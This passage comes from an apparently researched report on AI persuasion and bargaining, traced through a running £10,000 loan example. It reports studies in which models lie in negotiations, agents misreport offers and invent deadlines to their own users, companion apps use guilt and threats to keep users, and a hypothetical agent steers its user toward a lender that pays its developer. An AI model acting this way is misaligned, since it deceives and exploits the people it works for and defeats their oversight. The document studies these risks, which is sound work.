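Larger stakes could make AI less persuasive, because people take more time over big decisions and ask others for advice. But they could also make it more persuasive, because a seller can afford much longer conversations to win a £10,000 contract than a £1 donation, and someone who urgently needs £10,000 may be less willing to walk away. The small range of bonuses in the petition study and the book buyers' readiness to take a dollar don't show which effect is stronger.

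Researchers could test all this without leaving anyone worse off if they supplied the money that people stood to lose. Suppose they promise each participant £40 a month for 14 months. They make the first two payments so that people begin to treat the money as income. Then a seller offers each person cash today in exchange for the remaining 12 payments, which total £480. The seller offers half of the participants £475, which is a good deal for almost anyone, since the payments are worth about £472 today at a rate of 3% a year. The seller offers the other half £300, which is a bad deal even for someone with credit-card debt at 25%, because at that rate the payments are worth about £426.

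The researchers would randomly assign each participant to receive a plain written offer, or to deal with either an experienced salesperson on commission or an AI told to get a signature without lying. Testing both offers would help separate harmful persuasion from the kind of market making that Binder describes. If the AI mostly increased acceptance of the £475 offer, it would be helping people see a good deal, but if it also raised acceptance of the £300 offer from, say, 20% to 30%, it would be talking people into a bad one. About 300 people in each of the six groups would usually be enough to detect an increase of that size. With 1,800 participants, the 12 payments would cost at most £864,000.

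People who accepted would sign a contract, and their monthly payments would stop. A week later, the researchers would apply Tarsney's standard by showing them the full figures and asking whether they still endorsed the choice. They would ask again every few months, when the missing £40 was noticeable. At the end of the year, everyone who took the £300 would receive the remaining £180 with interest, so they would have at least as much money as if they had refused. Anyone in hardship could have their monthly payments restored immediately.

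The main ethical difficulty is that researchers couldn't tell participants about the refund beforehand, because a loss they expected to recover wouldn't be a real cost. Before people joined, the researchers could truthfully tell them that some offers might be poor, that sellers might not act in their interest, and that the study would withhold some details until the end. An ethics board would also have to decide whether to admit people with serious debts. Excluding them would be safer, but they may be the most likely to accept £300 today, so the experiment could underestimate how often AI would persuade people to take a real loan.

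## Testing whether AI gets better terms when it bargains

In most of the experiments on costly choices, the researchers set the terms and people decided whether to accept them. In a bargain, the two sides negotiate the terms. Suppose a seller would take as little as $225,000 for a house and a buyer would pay as much as $235,000. If they settle on $234,000 instead of $226,000, the buyer pays $8,000 more, even though nobody has changed the buyer's mind about the house. The buyer is still better off than if they had walked away.

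Skill at persuasion may not carry over to bargaining. AI seems to out-persuade experts largely by supplying more facts than they can, but bargainers often do better by withholding facts, especially the worst price they would accept.

### When a poor price becomes a harmful deal

That worst price, beyond which a party would rather walk away, is its reservation price. It depends on what the party would do instead. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of bargaining skill built from business-school exercises, measures each side's gain as the value of the deal to that side minus the value of its best alternative. The pie is the sum of the two gains. If the house sells for $232,000, the seller gains $7,000 and the buyer $3,000, so the seller gets 70% of a $10,000 pie.

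Every price between the two reservation prices leaves both sides better off, so a buyer who pays $234,000 has made a poor deal but not a harmful one. A deal harms a party when the price passes their true reservation price. A seller might talk the buyer up to $240,000 for a house that is worth only $235,000 to the buyer. Or the buyer might have set their limit too high because they didn't know that a similar house nearby was for sale at $228,000.

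In the £10,000 loan, the borrower's reservation price is the highest yearly payment worth accepting for 15 years. If the lender can raise money at 3% and every borrower repays, the lowest yearly payment it can accept without losing money is about £838.

| Borrower's best alternative | Highest payment worth accepting | Effect of agreeing to £1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Using savings that earn 3% | £838 | Harmful, and no other payment would benefit both sides |
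| A bank loan at 8% | £1,168 | Harmful, though any payment between £838 and £1,168 would benefit both sides |
| Card debt at 25% | £2,591 | Good for both sides |

A mistaken limit can be expensive. Someone with card debt who doesn't know that a bank would lend to them at 8% will think any payment below £2,591 a year is worth accepting. A lender could then charge them £2,500, more than twice what the bank would, without persuading them of anything.

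### Models that give way

The house prices come from an experiment on human bargaining. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with four small OpenAI models. Buyer and seller both knew the asking price of $240,000 and what similar houses had sold for, but neither knew the other's limit. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations.

| Who bargained | Median price | Seller's share of the pie |
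|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

People usually split the difference, but two of the models sold at the lowest price the seller could accept. Several models playing the seller revealed this price early, against their instructions, and a buyer who knows the seller will take $225,000 has little reason to offer more.

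The models also made poor use of a strong bargaining position. In another version, Shah and colleagues gave the buyer good alternatives and plenty of time, which should have lowered the price. When o4-mini had full details of the house, its median price was $235,000, the most the buyer could pay.

Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't bargain better, but they compared only small models, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest ones. Each model also bargained with itself, so a low price could result from a weak seller, a tough buyer or both.

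A model can also match people's results while bargaining quite differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then ran the same games with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from May 2024. Players started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1. A player who valued blue chips at 20 cents could therefore trade them for green chips with someone who valued them at 90 cents, and both would gain.

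In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. But people tended to propose trades that looked fair, which others often refused, while GPT-4o made generous offers that other copies of it usually accepted. A program that calculated which trades the others would probably accept did best, achieving 74% to 80% across all versions of the game. It proposed trades that would gain it a lot, and the others often refused them.

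A generous bargainer loses little when everyone else is generous too. A tougher opponent might have left GPT-4o with little of the gain, but Qian and colleagues didn't test this because they never put people, language models and the program in the same group.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A lender with months of messages from a borrower might know which terms the borrower cares about. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can use such knowledge to get better terms. They had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

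In their written reasoning, the informed models used the list to identify the other side's priorities early and accurately, but they didn't reliably get better terms. When only the seller had the list, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither side had one. The seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. Telling the models to name a concession and a demand before each offer didn't change how efficient the final deals were.

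The opening price predicted the final agreement much better than the models' priorities did. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) had found similar behaviour in older models. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was buying a camera, it paid an average of $445 if the seller opened at $550, $432 if the seller opened at $520, and $423 if it made the first offer itself. Anyone selling to such an agent could profit by opening with a higher price.

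Such knowledge did help o3 in the game about policy proposals, but o3 only had to choose which facts to reveal. The car seller had to give up some terms to win others over several rounds. A loan agent that offers one fixed contract has a task more like o3's.

### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu and colleagues tested a stronger model, GPT-5, against students finishing a negotiation course at a leading American business school. In one exercise, the two sides bargained only over the price of a property. Over 68 negotiations, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the gains from the deal, and the students took 39.7%.

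The other exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with several terms. The students took 53.8% of the value being divided and GPT-5 took 46.2%, but with 40 negotiations the difference could easily be due to chance. The students had just been coached for this kind of negotiation, in which both sides can gain by giving way on the terms they care about least.

GPT-5's lead on price may be smaller than it looks, because it was always the buyer. Zhu and colleagues didn't run the same exercise between two students, so human buyers might also have taken more than half. The students were bargaining for course credit, feedback and a chance in a lottery, which may have motivated them less than their own money would. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and later models may bargain better.

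Some weaknesses of the earlier models also seem fixable. Zhu and colleagues added software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each move. It helped weaker models a lot when they bargained over several terms, but made little difference to the best ones. Oh and colleagues improved models' bargaining by giving them scored feedback, without further training.

The best models were also good at increasing the total value of a deal to both sides. In a job negotiation where both sides could gain by trading concessions, pairs of students reached 87% of the maximum total value, pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 80%. GPT-5's result fits Binder's picture of AI as a market maker. AI advisers are meant to produce similar gains, such as the one in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), which proposes improved terms to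 both sides after two people have negotiated.

Some models lied to get better terms. Zhu and colleagues used an AI judge to look for lies when models bargained with each other, and checked its ratings against human annotators' ratings. Gemini 3 Pro's lie rate was about 40%, and Grok 4's was 11%. Lies were often more common when price was the only term, perhaps because the other side can't check claims about costs or rival offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, was 23% in negotiations over several terms and 50% in those over price alone. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share, though lying may not have been the cause.

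The damage a lie can do depends on what it is about. If the seller of the house invents a rival bidder, the buyer may raise their offer from $228,000 to $234,000, which is still within their limit. If the seller invents plans for a railway station next door, the buyer may decide that the house is worth $250,000. The lie about the station raises the buyer's limit, so they could pay far more than the house is worth to them and still think they got a bargain.

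### Guessing a hidden limit

A seller who can't change the most a buyer will pay may still be able to find out what it is. AISI has studied a related skill with a guessing game in which people try to hide facts and AI models try to infer them. The research covered 35 models and 5,060 conversations, and is part of the programme described in AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). In an earlier talk on AISI's work, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) called AI superhuman at extracting secret information from users.

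A simple example shows how much this skill could be worth. Suppose the seller would still take $225,000, but buyers' limits are spread evenly between $225,000 and $245,000. The seller names one price, which the buyer can take or leave. If the seller can't tell buyers apart, the best price is $235,000. Half of the buyers accept, and each sale earns the seller $10,000. A seller who knew each buyer's limit would ask each buyer for a few dollars less than that limit.

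| What the seller knows | Buyers who accept | Seller's average gain per buyer approached | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only how buyers' limits are spread | 50% | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Each buyer's limit | 100% | About $10,000 | Almost nothing |

Knowing the buyers' limits doubles the seller's gain and eliminates almost all of the buyers' gain. It also allows sales that would otherwise have failed. If the buyers' limits are correct, none of these deals is harmful, since no one pays more than the house is worth to them.

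The danger comes from limits that are too high. An agent that chats with borrowers about their finances might work out which of them believe that card debt at 25% is their only alternative. It could offer the loan to those borrowers at £2,500 a year and to everyone else at £1,150, and both groups would accept.

Inferring a reservation price could be harder than winning a guessing game. Buyers can bluff or refuse to discuss their budget, and many don't know their own limit until they see an offer. The guess also has to be fairly precise, because a seller who guesses too high loses the sale. But a lender with access to the borrower's bank records might need very little guesswork.

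### Project Deal: a market run by agents

People can also use AI to bargain for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025 with 69 employee volunteers at its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, and at what prices. Each volunteer then had an AI agent that posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without checking with anyone. Each volunteer had a $100 budget, and afterwards they exchanged the actual goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

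Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, but only one led to real exchanges. In that one, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two of the other copies, each volunteer had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The volunteers didn't know that the models differed or which market was real until they had answered a survey.

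Opus, the stronger agent, got better terms than Haiku. People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Some gaps were much larger. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

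Telling an agent to bargain hard made no reliable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. So a person with the weaker agent couldn't easily make up for it with tougher instructions.

People with the weaker agent mostly didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, volunteers rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku.

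With only 28 people, these rankings are compatible with anything from a slight preference for Haiku's results to a strong preference for Opus's. Some volunteers may also have noticed the prices but cared more about getting the right item than about saving $3. A borrower charged an extra £300 a year would have a stronger reason to compare offers, but would need another offer to compare.

The market was friendlier than most because the volunteers were colleagues, and at least one asked Claude not to haggle because he wanted to seem nice. The sums were small, and both models came from the same company. Anthropic also points out that the agents chose which deals to pursue, so part of the price gap may come from Opus finding better opportunities.

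A lower sale price didn't necessarily make a deal harmful, either. If the bike's owner would have taken $30, Haiku's sale at $38 still left them better off. The snowboard purchase is more likely to have been harmful, because an agent bought it for someone who already owned the same model. The agent evidently misjudged what a snowboard was worth to him because it had only a short interview to go on.

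### Other ways to lose through one's own agent

Models from other companies show gaps like the one between Opus and Haiku. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated shopping by AI agents, found gaps between model families and between models of different sizes. If a lender can afford a better agent than its customers can, it may get better terms from all of them.

An agent fails more seriously when it accepts a deal worse than no deal. Cosentino and colleagues note that agents in the shopping simulation sometimes went over budget or made unreasonable deals. In PieArena, most models always stayed within their side's limit, but Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 did so only 95% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 97.8% of the time. Zhu and colleagues had already screened out models that couldn't reliably walk away when no price would suit both sides, so agents in general may do worse.

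Such an agent could make a harmful deal even if its user's judgement is sound. Suppose the borrower tells it to pay no more than £1,168 a year, and the lender's agent replies that £1,500 is standard. If the borrower's agent agrees to exceed the limit and has the authority to sign, the borrower ends up with a harmful deal without ever talking to a persuader.

Even when a user has to approve the final deal as a safeguard, they may have to rely on the agent's account of the negotiation. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, studied this in 11,200 simulated runs with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In some runs, one of the two agents bargained alone, with all of its user's preferences in its instructions. In others, it had to consult a user, played by another AI, who could guide it and had to approve the deal. The user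 couldn't see the messages between the two agents.

Agents with a user got 13.7% better results on average. The gain fell to 7% when the user helped only at the start, and disappeared when the user sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you". The benefit came mostly from simple bargaining over money. In two games where players divided several kinds of goods, having a user made no reliable difference.

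But in 14.3% of games, agents misled or pressured their own simulated users. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Another told its user that it would close the deal in two minutes unless they objected, although the game had no time limit. Pan and colleagues found no link between this behaviour and how good the final deal was, so a user couldn't spot a misleading agent by looking at the price. Real users might ask harder questions, or they might approve whatever the agent recommends.

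These agents had no apparent reason to mislead anyone. A commercial agent might have one if its developer earned money from the other side. It could then steer its user, as the chatbots in the e-book experiment did, while appearing to bargain for them. Suppose it finds a bank loan costing £1,168 a year and another costing £1,250 from a lender that pays the developer £200 for each new customer. If the agent mentions only the second loan and the borrower takes it, the borrower pays £1,230 more over 15 years.

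The agent might even bargain the second lender down from £1,400 to £1,250 and truthfully report a saving of £150 a year. The borrower would think the agent had negotiated well. They would need to know which offers the agent had left out to discover the problem.

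## Checking how long persuasion lasts and whether a deal can be undone

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure people's opinions or choices within minutes of a conversation, but the £10,000 loan lasts 15 years. The few studies that contacted people again months later suggest that most of the change in their opinions fades. That would reduce the effect on an election next year, but it may not help a borrower who has already signed.

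### Most of the effect fades within months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone targeted for persuasion in their four studies to take a follow-up survey. In the three studies of UK policies, 2,782 people rated their policies again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points.

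The researchers hadn't registered a plan for this survey in advance, but people who had talked to AI were about as likely to return for it as people who had talked to humans. The small effect that remained makes it less likely that participants had merely said what the researchers seemed to want to hear, since few people would keep that up for months. AI's effect also didn't fade faster than the humans' effect, which counts against the idea that AI wins only shallow agreement by writing too fast for people to argue back.

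If AI's effect shrank at a steady rate over ten months, it halved about every 3.6 months. A side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found a faster decline. Researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised social media or gave a balanced view of it. The effect of the praise on opinions fell from 0.168 standard deviations at first to 0.101 three weeks later, which would mean it halved about every four weeks. Persuasion may fade quickly at first and then more slowly, though the two studies covered different subjects and the three-week estimate is imprecise.

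### Conspiracy beliefs and later corrections

The best-known evidence that AI can change minds for longer comes from an older experiment, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

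In 2026, the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis hadn't screened participants as the paper described, and that a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data that September. The number of believers in the main analyses fell from 2,190 to 2,044, but the main results held, including the effect at two months. Only the first of the two experiments, with 748 people after the correction, included the two-month check.

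Other researchers have found a similar immediate effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation with AI and by 1.4 points in the control group. There is less evidence about how long such effects last, though *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* also reports a durable reduction. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported that study.

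The conspiracy and policy results conflict less than they seem to. If AI's effect on policy opinions halved every 3.6 months, about two-thirds of it would remain after two months. Corrections to conspiracy beliefs may also last longer because they give people specific facts to remember, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about policies such as the pension age.

How long persuasion lasts may also depend on the kind of argument. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, reports that most attitude changes lasted a week, but only arguments told as stories still had an effect after seven weeks. People who vividly remembered talking to the AI had changed their attitudes more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. Someone persuaded to take out a loan might therefore still favor it after forgetting the arguments for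 it.

New information can undo persuasion faster than time does. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. This increased people's belief in the theories, but a later correction reversed the effect. Correcting a belief may not undo a deal, however, since a borrower who learns the truth about a loan after taking it out can still owe the money.

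### A signature needs only one moment

Persuasion can secure a deal if it lasts until the person signs, whereas a changed opinion affects next year's vote only if it lasts until then. In the donation study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later, but Save the Children kept the money people had already given.

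Suppose a borrower would normally rate the £10,000 loan at 45 out of 100 and will sign only if their rating passes 50. The agent raises it by 13 points, to 58, and they sign. They have 14 days to cancel. By the last day, their rating has fallen to 54 if the effect halves every four weeks, or to 57 if it halves every 3.6 months. Both are still above 50, so they keep the loan. The rating drops below 50 after about six weeks at the faster rate and about five months at the slower one. The first payment isn't due until a year after signing, so in both cases they change their mind before paying anything and still owe all £22,500.

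These figures assume that enthusiasm for a loan fades at the same rate as changes in opinion about policy and social media, but it might fade much faster. If the agent got the borrower to sign by having them picture the money in their account, their enthusiasm might be gone by the next morning, and the right to cancel would then be useful. But they would probably have to return the £10,000, which would be difficult if they had already spent it.

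Fading therefore helps people who can still get out of a deal and hurts people who can't.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect fades within weeks** | A monthly subscription: the customer cancels and loses a month or two of fees | The 15-year loan: the borrower returns to their old view but still owes the payments |
| **Effect lasts for years** | An investment fund with high charges: the customer could leave at any time but doesn't want to | Selling a home cheaply and renting it back: the seller loses a lot of money but may never complain |

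The borrower loses the same amount of money on the loan whether or not the effect of the persuasion fades. If it fades, they also spend years paying for something they no longer want, which makes the deal worse for them by most of the tests of a person's interests.

Lasting persuasion brings a different danger, because people who remain convinced don't complain, warn their friends or look for a cheaper lender. They may even take out a second loan. A regulator who relied on complaints would notice the borrowers whose enthusiasm had faded but could miss those who were still convinced.

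### Topping up the effect

An agent could try to prevent second thoughts by staying in touch. Suppose each conversation raises the borrower's rating by 10 points, and 60% of any increase remains after three weeks, as in the social media experiment. If they talked every three weeks, the rating would be 10 points above its starting level after the first conversation, 16 after the second, 19.6 after the third, and eventually about 25. This assumes every conversation works as well as the first. Later ones might have less effect if the borrower gets bored or has no doubts left for the agent to answer.

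Researchers haven't yet tested this properly, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it among the questions for future work. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes a chatbot that secretly tried to persuade people about basic income. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that its effect grew. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings for the subject went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further.

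However, people were exposed to little of this persuasion. Four in ten never encountered the subject, and when the chatbot did raise it, it typically spent only 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive chat. The secret persuasion also had a commercial drawback, because people rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A loan agent that raised its subject openly could expose people to much more persuasion.

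### Attachment can grow while enjoyment falls

Repeated contact might also win or preserve the borrower's consent through attachment, even if the borrower remembers none of the arguments. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by AISI and the University of Oxford on how attachment develops. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model to produce five versions. The coldest was formal and avoided forming a relationship, while the warmest joked, talked about its supposed feelings and tried to befriend the user.

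The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the versions. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday, some about personal matters and others about politics. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Relationship-seeking AI compared with relationship-avoiding AI | Change over the month |
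|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 11 points higher in the first session | The lead shrank to 4 points |
| Feeling understood by it | 10 points higher on average | Fell for both, and faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6 points higher on average | Rose for both, and faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| How helpful it was | No reliable difference | The gap stayed about the same |

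People became sadder about parting from the relationship-seeking AI while finding it less appealing. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Across the whole experiment, 23% of people wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. For every 23 people who used relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI, about one more showed this pattern. A month with the relationship-seeking AI had no detectable benefit for people's emotional health or social lives.

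When the experiment ended, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the longer or shorter study. Goodbye rates didn't differ reliably overall between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, partly because many users of the most relationship-avoiding version also said goodbye.

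A lender would probably care most about reliance, which included whether people acted on the AI's advice. Relationship-seeking behaviour raised reliance by less than 3 points, and the subject of the conversations mattered more. After one week, reliance was 7 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed politics, and after four weeks it was 10 points higher. A lender could also learn from the personal conversations which people were short of money.

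Moderate warmth produced the strongest attachment, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to the level of warmth with the strongest effect. An ordinary friendly assistant could therefore build much of the same attachment, so a seller might not need a specially designed companion.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Gausen describes the pattern as addiction-like. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots but that the evidence doesn't establish true attachment or a behavioural addiction. For deals, how the bond is classified matters less than whether it changes a costly choice. Kirk and colleagues didn't test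 this, since they didn't ask anyone to sign or buy anything. An average difference of 6 points in sadness seems unlikely to lead many people to take out a 15-year loan, but a seller could target the few with the strongest bonds.

### Apps that make it hard to leave

Some companion apps already put emotional pressure on people who try to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with a manipulative tactic, such as appealing to guilt or hinting at something the user would miss.

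The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 US adults in controlled chats. After people said goodbye, the tactics increased their engagement by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app and speak badly of it. According to a later summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, curiosity kept people in the chat less often when they suspected manipulation.

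Long relationships with an AI may bring stronger pressure. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Some companions said they needed the user's care or begged for love, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The study is too small to show how common this is.

An agent could use the same appeals on a borrower who wants to cancel. A companion app has some reason for restraint, because a user who quits in anger stops paying. A lender only needs to delay the borrower until the right to cancel runs out. A borrower who deletes the app in anger after that is still bound by the contract.

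A company that ran both the companion and the loan could also use the borrower's attachment to the companion as pressure. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. The company could hint that cancelling the loan would mean losing the companion, which would be a threat even if it never mentioned money.

### Nobody has tracked regret

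No study has yet checked whether people whom an AI persuaded to make a lasting commitment later regretted it. The donation follow-up measured a new decision, so it doesn't show how people felt about the original one. In the e-book experiment, people had their chance to reconsider during the same study, long before a purchase could have become a burden.

A useful study would also follow people who took the same deal after reading a plain offer, because some people regret any large commitment. It would record what people did as well as what they said, because someone who defends a loan in a survey, perhaps to avoid admitting a mistake, may still have asked the lender how to get out of it.

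The timing of borrowers' regret could help explain its cause. If many borrowers changed their minds in the first few months, before any payment was due, fading persuasion would be a likely cause. Regret that began only after someone lost their job would suggest bad luck. A lender that sells the same loan through both AI agents and human staff could use its own records to make a first comparison of when each group of customers asked to cancel or repay early.

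## Comparing experiments with sales, debt collection and fraud

If AI persuades better than trained humans, the companies and campaigns that use it should be getting results that human staff can't match. There is little sign of this so far. In the largest recent sales trial, a specially trained AI sold about as well as human staff, and in the most detailed study of debt collection, an older AI did much worse than human collectors. But someone who wants people to accept harmful deals may not need an AI that outsells a good salesperson, as long as it is cheap and can approach enough people.

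### Elections and influence campaigns

Tadepalli argues that AI's success in experiments hasn't carried over to politics or social media. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign propagandists haven't had much success either. OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models described five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

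The election result is weak evidence about AI persuasion. Seeing an advertisement made with AI is different from talking to an AI, and the half-point gain for Republicans could easily be due to polling error, which was four points. Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more useful. When one campaign had AI chatbots text voters, only 1.7% replied, but between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

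At those rates, texting a million people would produce 17,000 replies and between 1,700 and 3,400 very long conversations. Those numbers would rarely be enough to swing an election, but a lender selling the £10,000 loan might be very pleased with them.

Linch ranks AI below the median professional at real-world persuasion and, with "moderate uncertainty", gives more weight to AI's modest visible impact than to the experiments. Simon thinks being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

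### Fourteen extra signatures

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to get people's attention in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people it reached, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. This appears to be the source of the "73 of 8,000" figure in an August 2026 *Science* feature, which Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026) summarises.

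Suppose the chatbot had asked those 73 people to sign a petition, and had been as effective as the AI in the second petition experiment, which raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The campaign would have gained

73 × 0.197 ≈ 14 extra signatures.

If all 8,253 people had talked to it, the same effect would have produced about 1,626. With the 12.8-point effect from the first petition experiment, the 73 conversations would have produced only nine.

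This calculation is only an illustration, because the two studies involved different people doing different things. The petition experiments used paid participants in the UK, whereas someone who answers an American advertisement for a dollar might write two short messages and leave. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta, so 14 may be too high. It could also be too low, because people who respond to an advertisement about a petition may already care about its subject, and the AI in the petition experiments won most of its extra signatures from existing supporters.

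Low engagement also matters less when each success is worth a lot of money. Chen and colleagues spent about $270 on advertisements, gift cards and computing, or about $3.70 for each of the 73 conversations. A lender that can raise money at 3% gains about £7,907 from each £10,000 loan if the borrower pays in full. At that cost per conversation, the lender would still make a profit if only one conversation in 2,000 led to a signed loan.

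It is less clear whether AI is a cheap way to win votes. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. They assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect outside the survey, but that a video would keep only 1% when shown as an advertisement on YouTube. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the advertisements would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter.

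### Selling to people who are already shopping

An online shop has less trouble getting attention, because its visitors have come to look at what it sells. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied seven uses of AI at a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3%, the largest effect, while AI-written advertising had no detectable effect. But shoppers without the chatbot had no live help, so the study doesn't show that AI sells better than people do.

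*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial that included human staff. Tannenbaum's company trained a sales agent called Javo on 4.6 million commercial conversations, then tested it on 100 websites from May to September 2026. The company randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see Javo, to see a general-purpose AI model (GPT-5.2) with the same tools and instructions, or to see no agent. On 20 of the sites, some visitors could chat with the site's own staff instead.

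| Field trial | What the AI was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | No live help before purchase | Sales rose by 16.3% |
| Tannenbaum | No agent | Revenue per visitor rose by 10.0% |
| Tannenbaum | GPT-5.2 | Among visitors who chatted, purchases and other successful outcomes were 21.6% more common with Javo |
| Tannenbaum | Human chat staff | Such outcomes followed 11.26% of Javo's chats and 11.20% of the staff's |

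Javo matched the staff, but GPT-5.2 probably wouldn't have. If Javo's lead over GPT-5.2 was the same on the 20 staffed sites as on all 100, GPT-5.2's success rate on the staffed sites was about 9.3%, compared with 11.2% for the staff. Yet models of similar age comfortably beat professional canvassers at raising donations. This may be because AI's advantage in experiments comes largely from supplying information, and shoppers can already read the product page.

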